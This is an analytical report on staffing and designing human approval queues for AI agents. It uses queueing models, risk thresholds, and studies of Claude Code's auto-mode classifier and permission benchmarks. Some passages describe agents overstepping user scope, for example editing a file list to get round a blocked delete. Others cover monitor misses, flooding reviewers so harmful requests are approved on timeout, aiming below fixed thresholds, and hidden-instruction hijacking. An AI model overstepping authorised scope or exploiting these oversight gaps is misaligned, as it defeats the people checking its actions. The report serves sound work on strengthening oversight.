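A queue is *stable* if utilisation stays below 100%. Otherwise the backlog keeps growing. The four reviewers reach 100% utilisation when the company escalates 17.3% of actions. If it escalated 20%, the backlog would grow by 66 requests an hour, and the last request of the day would wait 73 minutes.

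*Little's law* connects the average number of requests waiting, Q, with the mean wait, W:

Q = λW

Little's law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any spread of review times, so it is useful for checking reported figures. The tianpan.co blog post *The Approval Queue That Became Your Critical Path* repeats an unsourced story about three people who together reviewed 200 items an hour while a backlog of 14,000 built up over 48 hours. It puts the average wait at six and a half hours. But the review rate and backlog imply about 490 arrivals an hour and, if items arrived steadily, an average backlog of 7,000. Dividing 7,000 by 490 gives an average wait of at least 14 hours, so the reported wait is possible only if most of the items arrived late in the 48 hours.

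To predict the wait, a model has to assume something about how irregular the work is. The standard model for several reviewers, called Erlang C, assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Any free reviewer takes the oldest request, and no request leaves the queue before somebody has reviewed it. Under these assumptions, van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the chance P that a request has to wait at all as

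P = (aˢ/s!) / [(1 − ρ)(1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s−1)!) + aˢ/s!]

The mean wait is P divided by the team's spare capacity:

W = P / (s/S − λ)

The chance of waiting longer than a time t is P × e^(−(s/S − λ)t).

At 15% escalation, a⁴/4! is 5.96 and the sum in the denominator is 17.33. Multiplying that sum by 1 − ρ gives 2.35, so P = 5.96/(2.35 + 5.96) = 72%. The spare capacity is 433.7 − 375 = 58.7 reviews an hour, so the average wait is 0.72/58.7 hours, or 44 seconds.

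| Share of actions escalated | Requests per hour | Utilisation | Requests that wait at all | Mean wait | Average number waiting | Wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 58% | 26% | 5 s | 0.4 | 0.06% |
| 15% | 375 | 86% | 72% | 44 s | 4.6 | 10% |
| 17% | 425 | 98% | 96% | about 6.5 min | about 46 | 71% |

Going from 10% to 15% adds 39 seconds to the mean wait, and going from 15% to 17% adds almost six minutes. The 6.5-minute mean wait at 17% is a long-run average. At 98% utilisation a queue takes more than a working day to reach that average, so a team that starts each morning with no backlog would see shorter waits on most days.

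When the team is close to capacity, small errors in the inputs matter a great deal. If the mean service time were 45 seconds instead of 33.2, the wait at 10% escalation would be 29 seconds instead of five, and the team could not keep up with 15% at all. Breaks have a similar effect. If the company escalates 15% of actions and the four reviewers take half-hour breaks one after another, only three people are working for two hours, and about 100 requests pile up. The full team then needs another hour and forty minutes to clear them.

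### Review times that vary

Erlang C fixes the spread of review times, but real reviewers may be more or less regular than it assumes. For a single reviewer with Poisson arrivals, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula allows any spread. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write it as a product of three factors:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

The first factor measures congestion, the second measures variability, and the third is the mean service time. The term c² is the variance of the service times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if review times are exponentially distributed, so the predicted wait is half as long in the first case as in the second.

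Kingman's approximation also allows for irregular arrivals. It replaces the 1 in the second factor with c_a², the same measure applied to the gaps between requests:

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c²)/2 × S

The approximation becomes exact only as utilisation approaches 100%, but people also use it at moderate loads. No exact formula exists for several reviewers with arbitrary service times, so a common rule of thumb is to multiply the Erlang C wait by (c_a² + c²)/2.

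A few very long reviews can raise c² a lot without changing the mean. Suppose 99 reviews in 100 take 21.4 seconds and the hundredth takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to phone somebody or read a long history. The mean is still 33.2 seconds, but c² is about 12.5. By the rule of thumb, the mean wait at 15% escalation rises from 44 seconds to roughly five minutes. A company can avoid much of this increase by handing any review that runs longer than, say, two minutes to a separate specialist.

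### Bursts, parallel agents and office hours

Agents often break the assumption that requests arrive independently, because one agent can start many others. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code had 17 sub-agents investigating different behaviours of a program at the same time. If 17 sub-agents reached a gate together while all four reviewers were free, the last request would still wait about 108 seconds.

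Suppose all the requests in the running example came in groups of 17, still totaling 250 an hour. The model for group arrivals gives a mean wait of 2 minutes 26 seconds instead of five seconds, although the reviewers would have nothing to do for more than a third of the time. Even with seven reviewers, the mean wait would be 36 seconds. Kingman's approximation badly underestimates the wait of 2 minutes 26 seconds. The gaps between requests have a c_a² of 33, from which it predicts only 86 seconds.

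*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) proves in general that when groups are large, a service can have low utilisation and still make people wait, and that its spare staff must grow in proportion to the size of the groups. The paper also applies its results to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City and finds that changing the pattern in which cases arrived might have helped. A company could likewise stagger its sub-agents, or combine their matching requests into one prompt, although a reviewer who misses a problem in the combined prompt would approve all 17 actions.

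Bursts also occur when many machines meet the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote human assistant for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some stalled cars also blocked other Waymo cars, as Stanford CIS pointed out, so the order in which assistants answered requests mattered.

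An expired password or a changed firewall rule could cause many of a company's agents to request approval at once. A sampling rule that requires full review after a bad result could cause a similar surge. The average number of requests an hour is little help in planning for these surges, so the company should decide beforehand which agents to pause.

Parallel agents also differ from telephone callers because an agent that stops at a gate can't send another request until it gets an answer. Erlang C assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many are waiting. With 46 requests waiting and only 60 agents, few new requests would arrive, so the queue would be shorter than the formula predicts. However, most of the agents would be idle.

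A simpler problem is that requests pile up outside office hours. If the agents in the example worked round the clock and the reviewers eight hours a day, the team could keep up only if the company escalated less than 5.8% of actions. At 5%, 2,000 requests would be waiting in the morning, and the four reviewers would need about six and a half hours to clear them while also handling the day's new requests.

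### How many reviewers to hire

Reviewing all 20,000 actions means an offered load of 23.06, so 23 reviewers would fall behind by about six actions an hour. With 24 the queue is stable, but 79% of actions wait and the mean wait is 28 seconds. The *square-root staffing rule* tells a company how large a margin to add:

s = a + β√a

The number of requests in progress averages a, and random arrivals make it fluctuate by about √a. The company chooses β according to how much waiting it will accept. By the formula van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give, about half of requests to a very large team wait if β is 0.5, 22% if it is 1, and under 3% if it is 2.

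With β = 1, full review needs 23.06 + 4.80, or about 28 reviewers. By Erlang C, 24% of actions would then wait, and the mean wait would be 1.6 seconds. If the number of actions doubled, the rule would give 53 reviewers rather than 56, because random fluctuations grow more slowly than the load. These figures count only people who are actively reviewing. If reviewers spend 80% of their paid time reviewing, the company needs 35 on shift to have 28 reviewing at once.

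The rule also works reasonably well for small teams. At 10% escalation it gives 3.8 reviewers, close to the four in the example. At 15% it gives 5.3, and adding a fifth reviewer would cut the mean wait from 44 seconds to eight. The rule assumes that requests arrive independently, so requests that arrive in groups need a larger margin. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) examines how to adapt the rule when demand is more volatile than expected.

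### One shared queue or a reviewer for each agent

The calculations so far assume that any free reviewer can take the next request. A company could instead assign each reviewer a quarter of the agents, but waits would be longer because one reviewer could be idle while another had a backlog. At 15% escalation, the mean wait would rise from 44 seconds to three and a half minutes. At 10%, it would rise from five seconds to 45.

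An assigned reviewer may work faster, however, because they already know what the agent is doing. Familiarity would have to cut the mean service time from 33.2 to about 25 seconds to match the shared queue's 44 seconds. That is plausible when the reviewer would otherwise have to read a long history, but unlikely for a short command. Familiarity may also help reviewers catch violations that only the history reveals. A sensible compromise is to send each request to its usual reviewer first, then to anyone free if it has waited for, say, 30 seconds.

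### Urgent requests first

Companies can also change the order of the queue. Suppose the reviewers always take irreversible actions first, though they finish the review they have already started. If both classes have the same service times, and ρ₁ is the utilisation due to urgent requests alone, the two mean waits are

W₁ = (P S/s)/(1 − ρ₁) and W₂ = W₁/(1 − ρ)

If the company escalates 15% of actions, including 160 irreversible ones a day, ρ₁ is 4.6%. The irreversible actions wait about six seconds on average instead of 44, and the others wait 46. Even if the company escalated 20% and the backlog of ordinary actions grew all day, an irreversible action would wait about nine seconds.

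This works because few requests are urgent. If half of them were, the urgent ones would wait about 10 seconds and the rest 78. The company should therefore assign priorities by a fixed rule and not let agents choose their own.

Priorities also make it easier to decide what to stop when the team is overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking how long requests have been waiting. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow requests down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a shared pool of experts and argue that the real drawback of an escalation is the delay it causes for every later request. In their model, the best policy escalates fewer borderline cases as the backlog grows. But once requests and AI errors pass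 a certain level, no policy can maintain the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit.

### Timeouts, retries and old information

A *timeout* determines what happens when nobody answers within a set time. Under "approve on timeout", the action runs. Under "refuse on timeout", the action is blocked, and the agent has to stop or find another way.

At 15% escalation, about 10% of requests, or 300 a day, wait more than two minutes. If the software lets these actions run after two minutes but keeps them in the queue, reviewers see them only after the agents have carried them out. If it removes them from the queue instead, reviewers never see them, but the requests behind them move up, so fewer reach the limit. For this case, a version of Erlang C with a fixed time limit gives 1.5% of requests, or about 45 unreviewed actions a day. At 20% escalation, it gives 14%, or 570 a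 day.

Approving requests on timeout thus weakens the gate most when the reviewers are busiest. The queue looks healthy because no request waits longer than two minutes. An attacker could also flood the reviewers with harmless requests until a harmful one timed out and was approved. Refusing requests on timeout is the safer default for actions that the company escalates because they can do serious damage.

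Driverless cars generally follow a form of refuse on timeout. Many are designed to pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on seven companies, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report points out that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without help. Similarly, an agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe place to stop, so it should ask for approval before the first step.

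Refusing requests reduces the load only if the agents don't ask again. Janssen and van Leeuwaarden (2013), in *Staffing many-server systems with admission control and retrials*, adapt the square-root rule to services where some requests are refused and then resubmitted. In the running example, false alarms alone could overload the team. If agents resubmit every harmless action that reviewers refuse (14.2% of them) until someone approves it, the 375 requests an hour become 437, which is more than the 433.7 the team can handle. The queue, which has a mean wait of 44 seconds without retries, would then grow without limit. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) covers customers who return, such as patients who need the same nurses several times. To reduce retries, reviewers should give a reason when they refuse a request, and the software should limit how often an agent may ask for the same thing.

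When call-centre customers hang up while waiting, which queueing theorists call *abandonment*, the queue gets shorter. Developers can go further and switch off the approval prompts if the wait annoys them enough, as many already do. This also shortens the measured queue, but only because the agent's actions no longer wait for approval.

The reviewer's information can also go out of date during a long wait. In 6.5 minutes the example's agents take about 270 other actions, and any of them might change the file or account that a waiting request concerns. Before executing an approved action, the software should check that the relevant details haven't changed since the reviewer saw them, and request approval again if they have. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Senator Markey's office that its cars would not act on outdated advice that conflicted with what their sensors detected. But US accident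 investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether the assistant was looking at old information, but the investigators' finding doesn't establish this.

### Faster work and longer queues

A tool can reduce the average time people spend on a task and still make tasks wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo show this with a model of a team that either does its tasks by hand or reviews drafts made by AI. A task done by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft. In 15% of cases the reviewer misses an error, and the same team later spends about 2.3 hours on average repairing it. Mean handling time, including repairs, falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25.

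If a task arrives every two hours, the mean wait by the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Most tasks take less time than before, but the occasional long repair holds up every task behind it. With τ for mean handling time, and subscripts A for AI and H for handling by hand, AI shortens the wait only if

(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − λτ_A)/(1 − λτ_H)

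Here the team supplies one hour of attention per hour. The left side measures how much more variable the AI-assisted work is. The right side grows as AI saves more time. It also grows as handling by hand gets closer to full capacity, because even a small saving matters there. In the example, the two sides are equal when 0.76 tasks arrive an hour. AI lengthens waits below that rate and shortens them above it. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the mean wait is almost five hours by hand and 3.1 hours with AI.

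AI can also let an overloaded team keep up with its work. If 1.1 tasks arrived an hour, the team would fall behind working by hand, but it could keep up if AI handled at least 61% of them. This works only if review time plus expected repair time is lower than the time the task takes by hand, however fast the AI drafts.

Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the effect and did not measure them in a company. Their model also treats the team as a single worker, so one long repair blocks everything. In a team of four, the other three could keep working, which should reduce the effect at moderate loads.

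Repair work may matter more than variability for an approval team. Suppose the four reviewers in the example also had to repair the damage from every harmful action that got through, and each repair took an hour. They would spend about 19 of their 32 hours a day on repairs and could review only 7% of actions instead of 17%. A company should therefore include repair work in the offered load or assign it to other people.

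### One operator, many robots

Engineers faced the same staffing question when one person had to supervise several robots. Roboticists call the number of robots that one operator can run *fan-out*. A simple estimate is 1 + N/I, where N is how long a robot works unattended and I is how long it then needs attention. If an agent works for ten minutes between requests and each review takes 33.2 seconds, one reviewer can handle an estimated 19 agents.

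That estimate assumes that the agents take turns perfectly. In a queueing model where 19 agents send requests to one reviewer at random times, each request waits about 100 seconds. The reviewer is busy 86% of the time, and the agents spend about an eighth of their time waiting in the queue.

Published ratios of operators to vehicles vary widely because the operators do different jobs. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), remote operators drive the lorries themselves, and 0.6 operators per lorry are enough to almost eliminate queues. Fewer than one per lorry is enough mainly because lorries stand idle between trips. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports a much more optimistic estimate by Goodall, who used queueing theory to calculate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts,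 could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. That interval is based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, which is not the same as how often a driverless car requests advice.

Waymo's current staffing is much denser. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, or at most 1.4 minutes of attention per car per hour if the whole fleet is on the road. Outsiders cannot calculate utilisation because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help.

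*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October 2026 and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need 467 assistants. If the 70 assistants cover an offered load of 55 with a margin set by β = 2, the square-root rule would give only about 406. The lower figure assumes that cars ask for help independently, which they did not do in the San Francisco power cut.

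Software developers run far fewer agents at once than the simple fan-out formula would allow. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers for *ParallelPilot*, and eight of them typically ran three coding sessions together. Each developer's maximum was mostly between three and eight, although one described handing out small tasks across 20 cloud sessions. They had to divide up the work, remember what each agent was doing and notice when one needed them, and they sometimes missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for input. An agent's wait therefore includes the time before anyone notices its request, which the formulas above omit.

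Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and tested it with 16 developers on short tasks. With the dashboard, participants completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, on average, supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

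## Choosing which actions a person must approve

The four reviewers in the running example can keep up only if the company escalates less than 17.3% of its agents' actions, so the company has to choose which ones to send them. Reviewing a random 14% of actions leaves 1 − 0.14 × 0.758, or 89%, of the harm unstopped. If a *filter* (software that sorts actions by risk before they run) instead escalates only 10% of actions, and these include 90% of the harmful ones, then 1 − 0.90 × 0.758, or 32%, of the harm gets through.

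| Per day | Random 14% | Filtered 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 2.8 | 18 |
| Harmful, stopped | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| Harmful, let through | 17.9 | 6.4 |
| Harmless, refused | about 400 | about 280 |

This filter lets the company stay within its limit of ten undetected harmful actions a day with its current staff, whereas random review would take 15 people. Reviewers also see nine harmful actions in every 1,000 instead of one, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect a little.

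### The filter's miss rate

Let m be the filter's miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it doesn't escalate. The undetected harmful-action rate becomes

p[1 − (1 − m)d]

Even perfect reviewers (d = 1) would leave pm, the harm the filter misses. People can therefore prevent at most a share 1 − m of all harm. In the example, m is 10%, so two harmful actions a day never reach a person.

To let through at most ten harmful actions a day, the company needs (1 − m)d to be at least 0.5. If d is 75.8%, the filter can miss up to 34% of the harm. If d is 63%, the lower end of the interval from the 50 seeded test actions, it can miss up to 21%, and if d is 50%, it cannot miss any. A limit of five a day would require m to be about 1% or less even with d at 75.8%, so improving the reviewers would be more realistic than improving the filter.

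A filter can always miss fewer dangerous actions by escalating more actions. When Turan used a language model to score 125 hard cases, it caught every dangerous action only when it escalated nearly every safe one too. The company can't calculate m from its review records, because missed actions never reach a reviewer. It has to estimate m by checking a sample of the actions that the filter let run.

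Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured how much detection can be lost when a filter selects which actions are reviewed. They replayed recorded runs of agents doing simulated office work, and a set of rules chose which actions a language model would audit, much as a filter would choose actions for a person to approve. Some rules applied to a single action and others to a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. Over five rounds, the same model rewrote the rules and its own instructions based on harmful runs that were missed and harmless runs that were wrongly flagged.

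| Actions audited | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Chosen by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |
| Chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |

The tuned rules needed 29% of the audits and kept almost nine-tenths of the detection. The original rules needed far more audits and found half as many harmful runs. Tuning also changed the auditor's instructions, so the choice of actions may not explain the whole difference.

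Ten of the 81 harmful runs were caught only when the model audited every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action, so a better auditor would not have helped. Two of those skipped actions were browser clicks that the log recorded by element number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

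The tuned system caught 95% of harmful runs in the set used for tuning, 78% in a second set and 72.8% in the final test. A company should therefore test its filter on cases that it did not use in the design. The detection figures may also be somewhat too high, because the auditing model sometimes refused to process a request, mostly when the run was malicious, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag.

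### When a review is worth the time

Once a filter gives each action a risk score, somebody has to decide how high a score justifies a review. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule for this. Their model concerns drafts written by AI, but it applies equally well to proposed actions. Let π be the probability, after a first glance, that an action is harmful, and K the loss if harm gets through. Let θ be the cost of a unit of reviewer time, including the delay it causes for other requests. Reviewing for a time r reduces the remaining risk to πe^(−κr), where κ measures how effective the review is. The reviewer wants to minimise the total cost

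θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term is the cost of the review and the second is the expected loss from what it misses. The slope of this expression is θ − κKπe^(−κr). At r = 0 the slope is θ − κKπ, and it increases from there. If it is already positive, even the first second of review costs more than it saves. So review is worthwhile only when

π > π\* = θ/(κK)

Above that threshold, the reviewer should continue until the slope reaches zero, which happens after a time of (1/κ) ln(π/π\*).

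Suppose a harmful action costs the company $500 and a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute when nobody is waiting. If 33.2 seconds of review catch 75.8% of harm, κ is about 2.56 per minute, and an action is worth reviewing if its risk of harm is above 1 in 1,280. An average action, with a risk of 1 in 1,000, is just worth reviewing. If a long queue raises the cost of time to $10 a minute, the threshold rises to 1 in 128. For an action that could do $500,000 of damage, the threshold at $10 a minute is only 1 in 128,000. The company should therefore rank actions by expected loss, πK, rather than by probability alone.

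Under this rule, reviewers check less when they are busy because θ rises as the team's spare capacity shrinks. θ is the extra waiting cost that a little more review imposes on everyone else. If the arrival rate and the spread of review times stay the same, θ is inversely proportional to the square of the spare capacity, so halving the spare capacity quadruples θ.

Bartolucci and Vivo work through a case in which risky drafts become more common. Utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%, but the threshold π\* rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 50% chance of containing an error now gets 13 minutes of review instead of 46. Substituting the optimal review time into the formula shows that every reviewed draft has a remaining risk of exactly π\*, so in the busier case a draft that has passed review still has a 33% chance of being wrong.

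These numbers are illustrative, and the thresholds are high partly because an error in the example is treated as only about as bad as losing five hours of reviewer time, or one and a half in the busier case. But the model explains hasty approvals without assuming that anyone is lazy or tired. In practice, reviewers may check even less than the rule recommends, because they feel the pressure of the queue while somebody else bears the loss, so the company has good reason to set the threshold in software. An attacker who learns a fixed threshold can aim just below it, so some low-scoring actions need random checks too.

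### Backlogs and unreliable filters

Wang and Rachev describe how software could set the threshold. When an action arrives with a risk score s, the software compares two costs and escalates if

c(s) ≥ h + V(q + 1) − V(q)

Here c(s) is the expected cost of letting the action run, and h is the direct cost of a review. V(q) is the expected future cost with q requests waiting or under review, so V(q + 1) − V(q) is the increase in that cost from adding one more request. This increase gets larger as the queue grows, and so does the threshold. The software only needs a table that lists the threshold for each queue length.

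Their model also allows for the automatic system becoming less reliable, perhaps after an update to the agents or a change in their work, so that the same score means a higher risk. Letting actions run is then more dangerous, which favours a lower threshold, but a crowded queue also becomes more likely, which favours a higher one to save reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the first effect is at least as large as the second. They assume that it is, arguing that in high-stakes work a missed error is far worse than a delay.

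Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold rises in riskier times while Wang and Rachev's falls, because the two thresholds measure different things. Bartolucci and Vivo set theirs on the true probability of error, which the reviewer always judges correctly. Wang and Rachev set theirs on a score that now understates the risk. Suppose a score of 20 used to mean a 1% risk and now means 4%. Even if the software raises its threshold from 1% to 2% risk, it has to escalate actions with lower scores than before.

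Wang and Rachev compared three policies in a simulation where tasks arrived too fast for the reviewers to check them all. The average cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with a threshold that adjusted to the queue, and 26.1 with one that adjusted to both the queue and the system's reliability. The comparison with the fixed threshold probably flatters their method. Under that threshold, an average of only 0.22 tasks were waiting or under review, so the five reviewers were almost idle, and a lower fixed threshold would presumably have done much better. Adjusting for reliability as well as the queue reduced the average cost only slightly, but it cut severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

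The safety standard limits the load a team can handle because it requires people to review some minimum share of actions. That share is larger when the automatic system is unreliable. If the required reviews take more work, on average over the long run, than the team can do, no policy can be both safe and stable.

Suppose the example's standard requires escalating 12% of actions in normal times and 40% when the filter is unreliable. If the filter is unreliable 10% of the time, the average is 14.8%, below the team's limit of 17.3%. The team can keep up in the long run, though the backlog grows by about 570 requests an hour while the filter is unreliable. If the filter is unreliable 20% of the time, the average is 17.6%, which is above the limit, so the company has to hire people, slow its agents down or accept more harm.

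### Reviewers who tire

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue. In June 2026, Turan showed in a simulation that escalating too many actions can let more harm through if people miss more when they review more. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Turan varied the share of the 125 actions that went to this reviewer.

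| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all go to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it. The simulation therefore shows that escalating everything can be worse than escalating less, but not that it is worse for real reviewers, and the 64% can't be applied to a real team. Two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, a far higher share than on an ordinary working day. Turan also points out that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

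A company can test for the same effect without knowing the shape of the curve. The number of harmful actions its reviewers stop is the number that reach them multiplied by d, so escalating more helps only if the number reaching them rises by a larger percentage than d falls. Suppose that raising the escalated share from 10% to 15% brings reviewers 19 of the 20 daily harmful actions instead of 18. If the extra 1,000 reviews a day lower d from 75.8% to less than 71.8%, the team stops fewer harmful actions than before. A drop that large is quite plausible, given how steeply refusals fell during the sessions in Anthropic's trial. The company can use seeded test actions to compare d at the two escalation rates, but it needs a great many of them to detect a difference of four points.

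### Software as the first reviewer

Coding agents increasingly let software make most approval decisions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes automatic review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, as the built-in starting mode on every plan. It works in three steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project folder. They also apply any narrow permissions that the user has set.
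2. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. A second stage then reasons about whatever the first has blocked, and can allow it.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. A person comes in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic left these out so that persuasive text from the agent, or from a malicious web page, couldn't sway its decision.

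People see only the actions the classifier has blocked, so they can correct its false alarms but not its misses. The overall miss rate is therefore at least as high as the classifier's, however good the people are.

In the first published version, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which did not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

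By August 2026, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it for two weeks. The main change gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On Apollo's synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

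The 7% can't be compared with the earlier 17%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious and the 52 earlier cases were well-meant overreach. Anthropic's article also gives no false-alarm rate for the stronger version, so it isn't clear whether that version blocks more ordinary work.

### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier on AmPermBench, a new set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a computer cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. The agents attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that exceeded what the user was entitled to change, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81%.

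Part of the gap comes from the fixed rules, under which edits to files inside the project folder never reach the classifier. These edits made up more than a third of the 253 actions. When the usual command for deleting stored files wasn't available, agents often edited the file that listed them instead, which had the same effect. This happened so often partly because of how the researchers had built the test environment, but the same gap exists wherever a file in the project folder controls something live. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

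Ji and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to the tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work, while AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a more specific reason. They ran the same tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, whose checkers let through 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions. The checkers blocked permitted and forbidden actions at rates that did not differ significantly. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that were in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. For example, one task asked the agent to delete old files in a certain range without saying that only the user's own files were allowed.

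Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and had the checkers judge the same actions again. (The first column differs a little from the rates above because the checkers don't always decide the same way twice.)

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
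| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model helped much less. Codex and Qwen Code missed as many actions as before or slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

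The stated scopes came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions rarely are. Even so, the results suggest that adding a sentence about whose files an agent may delete can reduce misses more than switching to a better classifier. A company also can't adopt a published miss rate as its own m, because m depends on how fully its users state what they allow.

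People could also help with Codex's remaining errors. Its checker rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of the 30 forbidden actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium in risk. Actions like these are good candidates for escalation because the user could quickly say whether they are allowed.

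### What people should still approve

The case for dropping most approval prompts is strong when developers would otherwise click through them in the middle of other work. In Anthropic's trial, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

Even dedicated reviewers may do no better than the classifier's own second stage. The first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones, which is close to the filter in the running example. If the four reviewers judged the flagged actions, 29% of harmful actions, or about six a day, would get through, and the reviewers would wrongly refuse about 240 harmless ones a day. If the second stage judged them instead, about three harmful actions a day would get through and 80 harmless ones would be wrongly refused. This comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of actions. It reverses if the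 classifier misses half the harmful actions, as it did when users didn't state the permitted scope.

Nearly all the favourable evidence also comes from Anthropic or from firms it hired. One of these, Trajectory Labs, used hidden instructions in 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the attacks worked only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the test could barely measure what the classifier adds. Willison, a programmer who blogs about the security of AI tools, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

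Anthropic advises against relying on the classifier for everything. When it announced the first version, it wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In the August article that made auto mode the default, it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is compatible with making auto mode the default, because people review badly when they face hundreds of routine prompts and may do much better with a short list of serious ones.

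In the running example, that list could be the 160 irreversible actions a day, which take one reviewer an hour and a half. These should require a person's approval whatever their score and however long the queue. Suppose two of the 20 daily harmful actions are among them. With its 17% miss rate, the classifier alone would let one through about every three working days. If a person also reviewed all 160, with d at 75.8% and mistakes independent of the classifier's, one would get through about every 12 working days. But in Anthropic's trial, people caught only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, one would still get through about every three working days despite the review.

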